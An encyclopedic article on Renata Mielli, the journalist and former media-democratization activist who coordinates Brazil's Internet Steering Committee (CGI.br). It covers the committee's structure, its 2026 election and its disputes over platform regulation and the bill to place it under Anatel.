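# Renata Mielli: from media activism to Brazil's Internet Steering Committee and science ministry

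## What is CGI.br, and what does its coordinator do?

Renata Vicentini Mielli is a Brazilian journalist who has coordinated the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (*Comitê Gestor da Internet no Brasil*, CGI.br) since March 2023. She represents the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) on the committee. NIC.br's speaker profile *Renata Mielli* also lists her as special adviser to the science minister and president of the board of NIC.br, the non-profit that carries out the committee's decisions.

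CGI.br sets guidelines for the use and development of the internet in Brazil. Its members come from government, business, civil society and the scientific community and share decisions, an arrangement known as multistakeholder governance. The committee is neither a state body nor a non-governmental organisation, according to the 2026 voter guide of Coalizão Direitos na Rede (the Rights on the Network Coalition), an alliance of 43 Brazilian digital rights groups and academic bodies. The guide is a useful account of the committee's history but hardly a detached one, since the coalition runs candidates for the committee and Mielli belonged to the coalition until 2023.

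### Origin and seats

The communications and science ministries created the committee by joint order 147 on 31 May 1995. Santos (2019) gives the same date in *CGI.br e a governança da Internet no Brasil*, slides written as an adviser to the committee. For the first eight years the government picked every member, including those who represented business and universities. In April 2003 three ministers, including the head of the Casa Civil (the president's chief-of-staff office), told the committee in Casa Civil's *Portaria 739* to propose a new model of internet governance by 25 May. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed Decree 4.829 on 3 September, after what the coalition describes as pressure from civil society.

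Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 4.829, de 3 de setembro de 2003* (2003) is still the committee's legal basis. It provides for 21 seats:

| Seats | Number | Who fills them |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ministries and agencies | 8 | The federal government |
| State science and technology secretaries | 1 | The secretaries' national forum |
| Recognised internet expert | 1 | MCTI |
| Business | 4 | Election, one seat for each of four segments |
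| Third sector (non-profit and civil society organisations) | 4 | Election |
| Scientific and technological community | 3 | Election |

Eleven of the 21 seats are therefore elective. In 2003 the eight federal seats went to the ministries of science, communications, defence, development and planning, the Casa Civil, the telecommunications regulator Anatel and the national research council. The names have changed slightly since then; for example, a Ministry of Management and Innovation in Public Services now has a representative. The four business segments are access and content providers, telecommunications infrastructure providers, the hardware and software industry, and companies that use the internet.

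The coalition counts the expert's seat on the government's side because a ministry chooses who holds it, yet the same engineer, Demi Getschko, has held it under very different governments. Casa Civil's *Portaria Interministerial N° 18, de 13 de Janeiro de 2004* (2004) appointed him, and he still held the seat in June 2026. Some months after his appointment, Casa Civil's *Portaria Interministerial nº 453, de 14 de setembro de 2004* (2004) confirmed the people whom business, the third sector and the scientists had elected. Committee members receive no salary for serving.

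### The coordinator

Under the decree, the science ministry's representative coordinates the committee and runs its meetings; the members do not elect a coordinator. The decree contains no explanation for this arrangement, but it kept an existing practice. Five months earlier, Casa Civil's *Portaria Interministerial Nº 740, de 2 de Abril de 2003* (2003) had made the ministry's representative, Arthur Pereira Nunes, the coordinator. Elected members serve three years and may stand again. The decree's 2003 text sets no term for the ministries' representatives, so a coordinator stays for as long as the government wants.

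Much of the coordinator's job is chairing meetings. CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 19 de junho de 2026* (2026), the minutes of an ordinary monthly meeting, shows Mielli rearranging the agenda when the labour minister cancelled a visit, calling on speakers and giving her own opinion along with everyone else. At the end of each item, she stated what she thought the members had agreed and asked whether anyone objected.

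That last step can be difficult. An evaluation panel had picked three research groups for a programme on AI's effects on the web. Percival Henriques, a third-sector member, found the scoring of experience too subjective and asked for a fourth group. Mielli argued that the programme was already expensive and that adding a group would not fix a biased selection. She went to lunch believing the members had rejected the idea. That afternoon, some members were unsure what they had decided, and Hartmut Glaser, the executive secretary, thought they had approved the fourth group. Mielli offered to reopen the debate if everyone wanted that. The members agreed on three groups, a second review of the selection that would consider diversity, and two more people on the evaluation panel, one from science and one from business.

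The coalition presents this slowness as the point of the model, since members listen to every sector before deciding instead of rushing to a vote. This approach also means that much depends on how fairly the coordinator words the agreement.

### What the committee can and cannot do

Article 1 of the decree gives the committee nine powers. It may set strategic guidelines for the internet and for how government and society organise domain name registration and the allocation of IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the network. It may propose research programmes, recommend technical security standards, help coordinate proposals for regulation, send representatives to technical forums and sign agreements needed to keep Brazil in line with international practice. It may also deliberate on any question about internet services referred to it and approve its own internal rules. None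 of these powers allows it to make laws, fine companies or order websites offline.

The June 2026 meeting produced three advisory documents. In one, a technical note on blocking applications, the committee advised that blocking at the infrastructure level is generally a bad idea and that whoever does it should avoid side effects on other services. Members approved the note unanimously after some argument over wording. Bianca Kremer, from the third sector, preferred "exceptional measure" to "last resort". Mielli asked for a statement near the top that CGI.br does not itself apply blocks. The committee's name could suggest that it does, but blocking orders come from courts and administrative authorities.

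The second document answered a consultation by the data protection agency, ANPD, on how to apply the "ECA Digital", Brazil's law protecting children and adolescents online. The third was a public note about what that law means for operating systems. The committee argued that many systems have no technical means of carrying out some of the measures, and that free and open-source ones need separate treatment. It may have influenced the agency. The committee had brought free-software developers together with ANPD at its annual Brazil Internet Forum, and Rafael Evangelista, a member from the scientific community, thought the agency had taken up their concern. That is one participant's impression, and ANPD remains free to decide otherwise.

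Spam is a longer-running case. In 2009, when the foreign press was calling Brazil the "king of spam", nine in ten e-mails sent were unwanted, according to Coalizão Direitos na Rede. The committee's anti-spam commission, set up in 2005, worked on the problem with Anatel, the justice ministry, companies and NGOs, and by 2015 Brazil had dropped to 25th in the spam ranking. The coalition credits the commission for the drop. Other causes may well have helped, but the commission's work did depend on voluntary participation.

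The committee's closest thing to formal authority comes from the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 law on rights and duties in the use of the internet. Under the 2016 rules that put the law into effect, the committee's role is limited to defining technical parameters for judging whether companies respect net neutrality, meaning equal treatment of traffic, and whether they store personal data securely.

Because of its in-between status, CGI.br could not register for the United Nations' twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society in December 2025, which was for governments only. MCTI instead asked the foreign ministry to include one committee member from each non-government sector in the official Brazilian delegation (CGI.br, 2025). The foreign ministry had included three such members at the ten-year review.

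### NIC.br and the money

A committee of unpaid members cannot run a domain registry. The decree allowed a public body or a private non-profit to run it instead, and NIC.br has carried out the committee's decisions and projects since December 2005. NIC.br is a separate legal entity with its own directors and staff, some of whom attend and speak at committee meetings.

Fees for registering addresses ending in .br fund NIC.br's other activities. It coordinates six centres, whose work ranges from handling security incidents to developing web standards. One of them, Cetic.br, has surveyed internet access and use in Brazil since 2005, and its figures are the main source on who is online. The committee also created traffic exchange points, where networks pass data directly to one another so that a message between two Brazilian cities need not travel over international links. Access providers can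 use these points on neutral terms.

The committee can direct large sums to research. In May 2026 members approved a partnership with Fapesp, the São Paulo state research foundation, and its counterparts in other states. CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 7 de maio de 2026* (2026) puts the investment at 150 million reais, although the items it lists add up to only 100 million. They include 10 million for a national centre on algorithmic transparency, 10 million for applied AI research centres and 30 million for data science, half of it for research in the Amazon region. Fapesp's existing agreement with the committee reserves 49% of the money for São Paulo, and Henriques asked whether the new partnership had to do the same. Mielli answered that the partners would settle that later, and the proposal passed because nobody objected.

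As coordinator, Mielli leads the committee's discussion of what it wants done. She also heads NIC.br, the organisation that does that work, as president of its board.

### The ten principles and the Marco Civil

The committee owes much of its reputation to ten principles for internet governance, which members began drafting in 2007 and adopted by consensus in 2009. Consensus meant that telecommunications companies and consumer advocates had to accept the same wording. Brazilians often call the list the *Decálogo*. It covers freedom, privacy and human rights; democratic governance; universal access; diversity; innovation; neutrality; directing action against illegal content at those responsible rather than at the network; security and stability; open standards; and a legal environment that keeps the internet open to collaboration.

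Neutrality was the contentious principle. The dispute was over whether an internet provider could slow down a rival's voice calls, or speed up a video site because its owner had paid. The principle allows traffic to be filtered or prioritized only on technical and ethical grounds, not for political, commercial, religious or cultural reasons. It was not legally binding in 2009, but five years later Congress made net neutrality a legal requirement in the Marco Civil.

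Coalizão Direitos na Rede cites several historians of the law who trace its first draft to the ten principles. The justice ministry and a technology centre at the Fundação Getulio Vargas wrote that draft. The coalition also concedes that the law was not the committee's work alone, since activists, members of Congress and companies fought over the text, partly through an online platform for public comment. Its *Plataforma em defesa dos direitos digitais* (2023) likewise credits mobilisation by civil society and other sectors. The committee seems to have contributed by having an agreed text ready when legislators needed one.

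The committee keeps returning to the Marco Civil. In May 2026, Mielli added two presidential decrees, 12.975 and 12.976, to the agenda, and CGI.br (2026) described them in its minutes as a new regulation of the law.

### The 2026 election

The eleven elective seats came up again in 2026. *Governo publica regras para eleições de 2026 do CGI.br* (Bucco, 2026) sets out the main rules, which three ministries issued in an order published on 10 June. A seven-member commission chaired by Mielli ran the process. The other six members were Getschko, Glaser, two representatives of ministries and two NIC.br staff. Any decision needed two thirds of the commission's members, in practice five. Appeals went to the full committee, and committee members standing for re-election could take no part in decisions about the vote. The right of appeal mattered because nobody on the commission held an elective seat.

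Only organisations vote in this election. To enter its sector's electoral college, an organisation had to have existed legally for at least two years, operate across a state or the whole country, show some work on internet matters, and submit ten documents. The coalition warns in its guide that many applications fail over simple errors, such as registering in the wrong sector. In May, the committee agreed to let applicants correct their entries until registration closed.

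Members disagreed more about the timetable than about the rules. Mielli wanted the winners appointed in December, within the current members' term, because the presidential election might otherwise delay the paperwork and leave seats empty. Marcelo Fornazin, from the scientific community, objected that registration fell in the July university break, when academic societies are hard to mobilize. Mielli replied that members could choose a longer process, but it would finish in 2027. According to CGI.br, the members compromised at the meeting by extending registration to 10 August and resetting the deadlines up to 23 October, while keeping the later dates, including the end date, as the electoral commission had proposed.

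Each organisation could nominate one candidate, and voting ran online from 9 to 13 November. In the third sector, the four candidates with the most votes take the seats and the next four become substitutes. The 2003 decree lets a third-sector organisation vote for up to four people, but according to the coalition's guide, each had one vote. Under the old rule, one well-organised bloc of voters could fill all four seats.

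The commission was to publish the winners on 19 November, and the Casa Civil and the ministries of science and communications were then to appoint them. No report of the result had appeared by early December 2026. Mielli's seat was not on the ballot because it belongs to the science ministry.

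## What did Renata Mielli do before she entered government?

Before she entered government, Mielli was an activist who spent more than a decade helping to run organisations that wanted to change who controls Brazil's media. She had graduated in social communication from Faculdade Cásper Líbero in 2003 and worked as a journalist, covering health, the supply of medicines, work, education and communication. From 2010 she took on a series of posts, many of them at once.

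| Organisation | Her role | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Barão de Itararé Centre | Coordinator | 2010–2023 |
| FNDC | Member of the executive | 2011–2020 |
| FNDC | General coordinator | 2016–2020 |
| CGI.br's digital inclusion chamber | Member | 2013–2020 |
| National Human Rights Council's communication commission | Member | 2015 or 2016 to 2022 |
| Coalizão Direitos na Rede | Member | 2016–2023 |
| Chamber of Deputies' communication council | Member | 2019–2020 |
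| CGI.br's content chamber | Member | 2021 or 2022 to 2023 |

Her published biographies differ on when she joined the human rights commission and the content chamber. A 2025 profile from NIC.br gives 2015 and 2022, while a biography on the website of ICEGOV, a conference on electronic governance, gives 2016 and 2021. A 2023 biography from CGI.br says she coordinates both the committee and the Barão de Itararé Centre. She may have held both posts for a while, or the text may have been out of date.

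### The Barão de Itararé Centre and FNDC

The centre, whose full name is the *Centro de Estudos da Mídia Alternativa Barão de Itararé*, studies and supports alternative media, meaning outlets outside the large commercial groups. It is named after Barão de Itararé, the pen name of the Brazilian humorist Apparício Torelly. Mielli's longest post was coordinating the centre, but her most prominent was at the National Forum for the Democratization of Communication (FNDC).

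FNDC, a federation of groups that dates from 1991, is part of the movement for media democratization, which opposes concentrated media ownership and wants more public and community media. Many of its allies work mainly on other issues. Two trade union federations, the national students' union and movements of landless and homeless workers sent people to an FNDC meeting at the University of Brasília in May 2017. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news outlet that covered the meeting, reported that these movements saw communication as important to building a "popular" project for the country. So they wanted political change as well as fairer coverage.

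### The argument over who owns the media

The movement argues that when a few groups own the channels most people watch, those groups decide what counts as news and who gets to answer back. At the 2017 meeting, the blogger Eduardo Guimarães described his own experience. Police had taken him in for compulsory questioning about a suspected leak from Operation Car Wash, a large corruption investigation. Four editions of *Jornal Nacional*, the main evening news programme on Globo, Brazil's largest television network, then showed his face, and he lost work contracts. "Half a dozen families control everything," he told Brasil de Fato. The number is a figure of speech, but his story shows why activists worry about concentrated ownership. One programme could seriously damage someone's reputation, and a blogger had no comparable way to reply.

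Brazil's 1988 Constitution supports part of this case because it forbids media monopolies and oligopolies, but it defines neither term, so the ban has little effect without ordinary legislation. FNDC campaigned for a media law under the name *Para Expressar a Liberdade* ("To Express Freedom"). In a journal article on the campaign, also titled *Para Expressar a Liberdade*, Vieira Junior describes media regulation as central to the agenda of social movements and examines how political openings and obstacles related to activists' methods.

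Broadcasters and other critics replied that "social control" of the media would threaten press freedom. Some of the disagreement was about the phrase. In Brazilian public policy, *controle social* usually means citizens overseeing the government, for example through local health councils. Applied to the press, it can sound as though society, or a government claiming to speak for it, would supervise newsrooms. The critics' worry is reasonable even if the activists mean well, because an authority that can break up a media group can threaten to do so when it dislikes the group's reporting.

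How serious this danger is depends on what a law contains. A vague duty to be "balanced" gives a regulator far more room for revenge than a fixed limit on how many stations one group may own. The Constitution already makes it hard to punish a broadcaster by taking away its licence. Cancelling one early requires a court ruling, and refusing to renew one requires the votes of at least two fifths of Congress.

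Activists also objected to other ways governments apply pressure. Jornal GGN's *Carta Comunicação Democrática é Vital para a Democracia* (2022), an open letter on communication policy, includes complaints about how the federal government distributed its advertising money and about politicians' abuse of radio and television licences.

### The fight over EBC

*Empresa Brasil de Comunicação* (EBC), the federal public broadcaster, dates from 2007. The movement had long wanted a broadcaster that was publicly owned but not the government's mouthpiece. Sergio Mamberti, an actor who had worked at the culture ministry and helped set up EBC, called it a dream come true.

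In 2016 Congress impeached and removed President Dilma Rousseff, and her vice-president, Michel Temer, took over. Temer's government removed EBC's president, Ricardo Melo, and abolished its Curator Council, through which people outside the government oversaw the broadcaster. Melo and Rita Freire, the council's former president, spoke at the 2017 meeting. Melo complained that EBC now answered to the president of the republic.

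Mielli, then FNDC's general coordinator, attributed the changes to the kind of government Brazil had. "We built windows," she said, but she argued that a government that had not won at the polls needed to silence dissenting voices. Like most people at the meeting, she called Rousseff's removal a coup. That description is contested, because Temer had been elected vice-president on Rousseff's ticket and his supporters regarded the impeachment as lawful. Someone who thought the impeachment was proper could still object to EBC, the public broadcaster, losing the council that kept it at a distance from the government.

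The next government, under President Jair Bolsonaro, took office in January 2019 and went further, merging EBC's programming by decree with that of NBr, the government's own channel. FNDC saw this as the dismantling of public communication.

The EBC affair gives the commercial broadcasters' objection some force. Two successive governments changed a public broadcaster to suit themselves, and the safeguard against this was easy to abolish. FNDC concluded that public media need stronger protection, but a sceptic could conclude from the same events that the Brazilian state should have as little power over the media as possible.

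### *Calar Jamais!*

FNDC launched *Calar Jamais!* ("Never be silenced!") in 2016, the year Mielli became general coordinator. People could report violations of free expression through a website, and FNDC could keep their names secret. It promised to investigate the reports, publicise them and pass them to authorities in Brazil and abroad, including the Organization of American States and the United Nations. The movement had previously used the same site to seek new rights, and its address was the name of the earlier campaign for a media law.

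The campaign took a broad view of free expression. When Brasil de Fato reported the launch, students were occupying more than 870 schools to protest a reform of secondary education. The education ministry had asked head teachers to identify the students involved, and the report described that request as one of the violations the campaign was responding to. A year later, in October 2017, activists organised a national week of debates and cultural events around *Calar Jamais!*. In Recife, according to Brasil de Fato, they also continued their older agenda by holding a public meeting with a city councillor about what the municipality could do for community media.

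In June 2019 FNDC relaunched the campaign against Bolsonaro's government. Its *Calar Jamais! Manifesto em defesa da liberdade de expressão e da democracia* (2019) is signed by the organisation, not by Mielli, who was its general coordinator at the time. According to the manifesto, censorship before the impeachment usually took the form of lawsuits to block or remove material, brought by politicians, members of the security forces or, most often, large media companies suing alternative journalists. Since then, the federal government had also become a source of censorship. Among other things, the manifesto accuses Bolsonaro of ordering a journalist's dismissal, calling media companies enemies and making it easier to keep official documents secret.

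This put FNDC in the unusual position of defending the press, including the big companies, against the president while still naming those companies as the main source of lawsuits against smaller outlets. The two complaints are compatible, since a company can mistreat others and be mistreated itself. Together they make it harder to dismiss FNDC as simply hostile to commercial journalism.

The manifesto's statistics are weaker than its examples. It cites a finding by Artigo 19, a free-expression organisation, that threats against and murders of journalists and bloggers rose by 30% in 2018. The increase is worrying, but it came before Bolsonaro took office. The manifesto also cites Brazil's fall in the Reporters Without Borders press freedom ranking, from 103rd in 2017 to 105th in 2019. That is a small drop, and a country's rank also depends on how other countries do.

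FNDC published a second campaign report, *Violações à liberdade de expressão no Brasil*, in October 2022, when Beth Costa had already succeeded Mielli as general coordinator. The report came out ten days before the run-off between Bolsonaro and Lula, so it was also a contribution to an election campaign. *Censura e autoritarismo* (2022), an article on the website of the left-wing political group Democracia Socialista, puts the number of complaints at 110 from June 2019 to February 2022. This total is useful as a record of cases, but it cannot show whether violations were becoming more common because it depends on which cases come to FNDC's attention.

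### From broadcasting to platforms and data

In the 2019 manifesto, FNDC also said it no longer wanted only to react to violations, but to have a debate about what freedom of expression means today, who holds it and what its limits are. Disinformation and hate speech had made the question of limits pressing. The manifesto accuses members of the government and Bolsonaro's sons of using social networks to expose journalists to online mobs. This was awkward for a movement that had seen the internet as a way around the big broadcasters. Charô Nunes, of the group Blogueiras Negras ("Black Women Bloggers"), had said at the 2017 meeting that most people thought of social networks as free, but Black women who campaigned there still faced daily silencing.

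Mielli joined CGI.br's chamber on universal access and digital inclusion in 2013, three years before she took charge of FNDC. The chambers are advisory groups on particular subjects, and civil society organisations use them to take part in the committee's work without holding one of its 21 seats.

She was also a member of Coalizão Direitos na Rede for seven years, starting in its first year. The coalition grew out of *Marco Civil Já!*, a campaign to get the Marco Civil passed. Its founding organisations expected further fights over the internet and thought they would do better together, so they issued a joint declaration in 2016. According to the coalition, its main aims include universal internet access, privacy and data protection, and freedom of expression online. It also aims to strengthen CGI.br, the committee Mielli now coordinates, and keep it multistakeholder.

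The coalition had 56 member organisations in 2023 and 43 in 2026. Its members have included FNDC, the Barão de Itararé Centre, the Brazilian branch of the world association of community radio stations, free-software groups, consumer associations and university research centres. Since members are organisations, Mielli presumably took part on behalf of FNDC or the Barão de Itararé Centre. Her biographies record her membership but do not credit her with any particular campaign.

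Its best-known campaign was *Seus Dados São Você* ("Your Data Is You"), which supported a general data protection law and an agency to enforce it. Between 2018 and 2020, members spoke at public hearings, published analyses and tried to find wording that different sectors could accept. Brazil adopted the law and created the agency. The coalition calls its role fundamental. That is hard to check from its account alone, but the approach it describes is a plausible way to pass a law that affects almost every company. The coalition also opposed data caps on home broadband and called for a ban on facial recognition in public security. Later it campaigned for the regulation of digital platforms.

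The media movement objected that a few private companies decided what Brazilians could see and hear, and by the early 2020s its members were making that objection about platforms as well. They also kept their older demands. The 2022 open letter covers EBC and broadcasting licences as well as internet access and disinformation. It also discusses a dispute over telecommunications assets worth more than 100 billion reais, which it argues should return to the state.

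### Seats on official bodies

While she was an activist, Mielli also sat on bodies attached to the state. One was the National Human Rights Council's Permanent Commission on the Right to Communication and Freedom of Expression. Its name presents communication as a right in itself, which was also FNDC's position. The commission and FNDC were close, and a record from the Senado Federal, the upper house of Congress, lists Beth Costa as the commission's coordinator and FNDC's general coordinator at the same time. The council came under the human rights ministry, so a critic of Bolsonaro's media policy was running a commission within his administration's structure.

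Mielli sat on the Chamber of Deputies' communication council in 2019 and 2020, her last two years as head of FNDC. She then joined CGI.br's chamber on content and cultural goods, which discussed taxing platforms and how to keep journalism financially viable during the committee's 2020–2023 term. Both questions connected her earlier work on the press to the newer debate about technology companies. She was still a member of the CGI.br chamber when the government chose her to coordinate the committee.

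### Her doctoral research

Mielli also studied these changes in the doctoral programme in communication sciences at the University of São Paulo (USP). She seems to have finished between 2025, when her NIC.br profile listed her as a student, and 4 December 2026, when Jeronymo (2026) called her a doctor in the field in *Comitê Gestor da Internet no Brasil*, a report for the public news agency Agência Brasil.

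Mielli's publications with Anderson Vinícius Romanini, also of USP, reflect her academic interests. They presented *Social media platforms, algorithmic mediation and the emotional turn in communication* (Mielli and Romanini, 2022) at a conference on biosemiotics, the study of signs in living things. They developed the argument in a book chapter, *O Cenário de Disrupção na Esfera Pública Mediada por Sistemas Automatizados* (Mielli and Romanini, 2025).

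The chapter compares two ways of spreading information. In the older one, a single newspaper or station addressed a large audience, and institutions such as news companies and political parties gave information credibility. On platforms, many people address many others, and machine-learning systems decide who sees what. What a message says then matters less than its sender's popularity and how the system sorts the audience. A 280-character post or a 15-second video also has little room for an argument, so content spreads by provoking an immediate moral or emotional reaction. Users also see the same claim repeatedly and start to see a pattern, although the repetition adds no evidence.

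Mielli and Romanini explain why this matters using four ways of settling on a belief that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described in 1877: people cling to what they already think, accept what an authority tells them, choose what appeals to them, or work towards the truth in dialogue with other inquirers. Mielli and Romanini argue that platforms encourage the first two. The fourth resembles what the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas called the public sphere, the social spaces in which people debate matters of common interest and put pressure on the state. Platforms make money from personal data and don't need their users to reach an understanding. The chapter concludes that democratic politics is impossible without a public sphere.

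This is a theoretical argument, and some of its factual steps need more support. According to the chapter, platforms profile users by five personality traits, including extroversion and emotional stability. The work it cites for the traits dates from 1992, before social media existed, so it cannot show that platforms use them. The chapter also relies on the idea of "filter bubbles", in which algorithms show people only views like their own, but researchers dispute how far this happens.

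The chapter is also in tension with Mielli's earlier work, because it describes a loss of trust in institutions that once held public debate together, including the news companies whose power FNDC had spent decades opposing. But Mielli and Romanini call that trust fragile and argue, following the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, that control of the media has always helped to keep the powerful in power. In their account, platforms added a new layer to that concentration of power and made it harder for people to argue about it on common ground.

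## How did she come to lead CGI.br, and what has it done since?

Mielli became coordinator at the invitation of Luciana Santos, the science minister. Santos and the ministers of communications and the Casa Civil signed *Portaria Interministerial nº 6.894, de 28 de março de 2023* (Ministério da Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovação, 2023), which made Mielli the science ministry's representative on the committee in place of José Gustavo Sampaio Gontijo. The order took effect on publication on 31 March, the day of a committee meeting.

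Gontijo and Mielli chaired that meeting together. According to the minutes from CGI.br (2023), Mielli told members that her background was in social movements and the third sector. She had never held a seat on the committee, although she had followed its work for years. She said she had accepted the role only because she considered strengthening multistakeholder governance a fundamental and strategic challenge for Brazil. She argued that a purely technical view of the internet was too narrow, because people needed it to support democracy, social inclusion and rights.

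Bia Barbosa, from the third sector, pointed out that Mielli was the first woman to coordinate the committee, and several others repeated it. Marcos Dantas, from the scientific community, believed she was also the first coordinator from outside a technical field. James Görgen, an alternate for the economy ministry, recalled that he and Mielli both came from the media democratization movement, so she was not the only former campaigner among the government's representatives.

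### A campaigner in a government seat

Mielli had spent years on one side of many arguments between the sectors, and now had to broker agreement among them. Barbosa said the third sector had great expectations that the new period would differ from the last. Demi Getschko, the committee's internet expert, praised the committee for keeping a steady course regardless of who was in government.

Several members thanked Gontijo for calming the committee in a turbulent period. He advised Mielli to listen, because solutions usually came from the members themselves. He said people had at times wanted to control the committee too much. He thought friction between sectors was useful, and that a result that leaned too far to one side was wrong and would probably lead to regret.

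An exchange two years later, recorded in the May 2025 minutes (CGI.br, 2025), shows her trying to do this. Barbosa, speaking for the third sector, Mielli's own former sector, condemned Alexandre Freire, a board member of the telecoms regulator Anatel, for missing meetings and not answering the committee's requests to see him. Mielli interrupted to say that she had spoken to Freire, who had explained his absences and was willing to talk. But she had also pressed him for Anatel's position on a bill that threatened the committee.

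### The 2023 consultation

The committee was working on platform regulation before Mielli arrived. A working group led by Henrique Faulhaber, from the business sector, had held a workshop. CGI.br's report on it, *Relatório da Oficina realizada pelo GT Regulação de Plataformas*, covers competition, transparency, content moderation and recommendation algorithms. At Mielli's first meeting, Faulhaber had a public consultation almost ready and planned to launch it in Brasília on 25 April.

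Participants answered questions on a website, grouped by theme, and everyone could read all the answers. They could not attach documents. Görgen and Mozart Tenório, Anatel's alternate, wanted to accept files by e-mail because many organisations had papers ready to send. Mielli replied that people would then send papers instead of answering the questions, which would make the results much harder to organise. Members had also agreed that all contributions should be open. The format made the answers public and comparable, but it favoured organisations with time to complete a dense questionnaire.

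Few people had answered the consultation by 19 May (CGI.br, 2023). Mielli thought the numbers were reasonable because most interested organisations were busy with PL 2630, the "Fake News Bill". She suggested simpler publicity for non-specialists and computers at the Brazil Internet Forum where people could respond. Percival Henriques, from the third sector, worried that personally inviting people to take part would skew the answers. Rafael Evangelista, from the scientific community, replied that a consultation is meant for listening, not scientific measurement.

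The consultation eventually received more than 1,300 contributions, according to *Principios para la regulación de redes sociales* (Oms, 2025). One organisation could contribute under several themes, so this is not a count of participants. CGI.br's report on the results sorts the answers into risks and ways of reducing them. The economic risks include market concentration, obstacles to alternative kinds of platform, and a tax system that does not suit platforms' business models. Another group of risks concerns digital sovereignty, including Brazil's control over critical infrastructure. The consultation therefore gave the committee a much wider agenda than disinformation, but, as Evangelista's remark implies, it does not show what Brazilians in general want.

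### The defence of PL 2630

By 27 April 2023 Orlando Silva, the deputy in charge of PL 2630, had settled everything in the bill except who would supervise the platforms, according to Congresso em Foco, a political news site. Three days later the site reported that CGI.br was demanding a place in the supervisory body. Mielli said the committee had only offered, in its note, to help within its existing powers and had not taken a position on how supervision should work.

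The evangelical caucus in Congress objected because its members feared restrictions on what they could post, and its leader thought the committee's role would give the government too much power over how the law was applied. Mielli publicly called the fear of restrictions unfounded. On government power, she complained to the committee that deputies had used an outdated version of its decree to argue that the government dominated it.

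The objection was exaggerated but not baseless. The seat count supports Mielli, because the government side is in the minority even with the expert included. But she was a ministry's appointee herself, and a president can rewrite the decree that sets the seat count.

Members disagreed about what to ask for. Tenório wanted the committee to state clearly that it was not a regulator and did not intend to become one. A commission of the Brazilian bar association had proposed a three-part supervisory system that included the committee, but the association's president disowned the plan. Barbosa explained that Coalizão Direitos na Rede, Mielli's former coalition, wanted a new body with expertise in content moderation. Because the political climate made that difficult, it was interested in arrangements that put CGI.br near the centre. Mielli proposed going to Congress to explain the committee's structure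 and positions, and most of the members who spoke supported the idea.

The bill never came to a final vote. The Chamber of Deputies had agreed to treat it as urgent, but conservative members held up the vote, and in 2024 the bill went back to a working group, according to Congresso em Foco's *Governo abraça projeto da bancada evangélica para regulamentação das redes* (2025).

### The bill to put CGI.br under Anatel

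In November 2024, Deputy Silas Câmara proposed a bill, *PL 4557/2024*, that would make the committee subordinate to Anatel.

| | Rules in force | PL 4557/2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Science ministry | Anatel |
| Legal basis | Presidential decree | Law passed by Congress |
| Strategic guidelines for the internet | Committee sets them | Public authorities set them |
| Registry of .br addresses | NIC.br | Anatel, directly or through a public or non-profit body |
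| Seats | 21 | 22, with one each for the Chamber and the Senate |
| Members' terms | Three years for elected members, who may stand again | Three years, with no reappointment |

People from outside the state would hold 12 of the 22 seats, but the bill leaves the method of choosing them to later rules and does not guarantee an election.

Câmara argued that a "simple decree" was a weak foundation for something as important as the registry. He also objected that the committee's legal nature was unclear and that it did not regularly report its income or actions to any supervisor. Yet he praised its work, citing 5.3 million registered .br addresses, and wanted to combine its expertise with Anatel's legal stability.

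The committee approved its reply on 25 April 2025. CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre o Projeto de Lei nº 4.557/2024* (2025) complains that nobody had consulted the committee. It points out that the committee publishes records of its meetings, NIC.br publishes its accounts, and government representatives hold three of the seven seats on NIC.br's board. It also argues that other countries and international bodies keep the regulation of physical networks separate from the management of internet names and protocols. This is probably its best argument, because network owners and online services often have opposing interests. Its argument about accountability is weaker, because publishing accounts is different from answering to an outside supervisor. Congress could require such supervision and give the committee a firmer legal basis without putting it under Anatel.

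FNDC, the Barão de Itararé Centre and Coalizão Direitos na Rede defended the committee, predictably, since Mielli had belonged to all three. Support from business is more telling. In ABES's *Manifesto do Setor de TI sobre o PL 4557/2024* (2025), eight information technology associations called the bill unconstitutional, partly because a member of Congress was trying to reorganise the executive branch. Abrint, an association of internet providers, had also backed the committee, and its congress included a symbolic show of support with T-shirts. The Internet Society, an international non-profit that promotes an open internet, defended the existing model in an open letter.

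Mielli met Davi Soares, the deputy reporting on the bill, and found him open to dialogue. NIC.br set up a "situation room" to coordinate its legal, technical and communications staff. By late May the first deadline for amendments had passed with none submitted, and another deputy, Jandira Feghali, had asked the Chamber to send the bill to its science and technology committee as well. Tenório told members that Anatel had no control over the bill and welcomed CGI.br taking the lead in talking to Congress. The bill had not changed CGI.br's status by December 2026, when Jeronymo still described it as linked to the science ministry.

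Câmara was also president of the evangelical caucus, and in early 2025 the government adopted another of his bills, PL 4691/2024, as its proposal for regulating social media. This was awkward for the government, because it was promoting one of his bills while Mielli's ministry was tracking the other as a threat.

Anatel and the committee also disagreed over Norma 4, a 1995 rule on using the public telecoms network for internet access. Anatel's board approved its repeal in April 2025, according to minutes from CGI.br (2025). The committee published a note on the decision, and Mielli warned that the repeal could end up in court. Tenório answered that the general telecommunications law still kept internet services separate from telecoms. Mielli asked members to discuss the repeal separately from PL 4557 to avoid friction inside the committee, where Anatel has a seat.

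The committee also had to deal with "fair share", a proposal to charge large platforms for using network infrastructure. Anatel had gathered evidence on it twice. Mielli wanted the committee to offer both an opinion and a technical analysis of how the charge would affect the network and net neutrality.

### Meta and the ten principles of 2025

In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and relax some of its rules on speech. Brazil's attorney general's office held a public hearing, where Mielli called the changes a setback in the fight against fake news, as Congresso em Foco reported on 22 January. In a submission to the hearing, her former allies at Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) called for democratic public regulation with a strong basis in legislation and more detailed administrative rules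 that could change as needed.

The committee then set out what such regulation should protect. It opened draft principles for public consultation in May and June 2025 and revised them after reading the comments, according to CGI.br's *Princípios para a Regulação de Plataformas de Redes Sociais*. Members could not finish on 18 July, so Mielli reconvened them on 4 August to settle the remaining points (CGI.br, 2025). The resolution contains ten principles, as did the committee's 2009 list, and names defending national sovereignty, democracy and the rule of law as aims of regulation (CGI.br, 2025).

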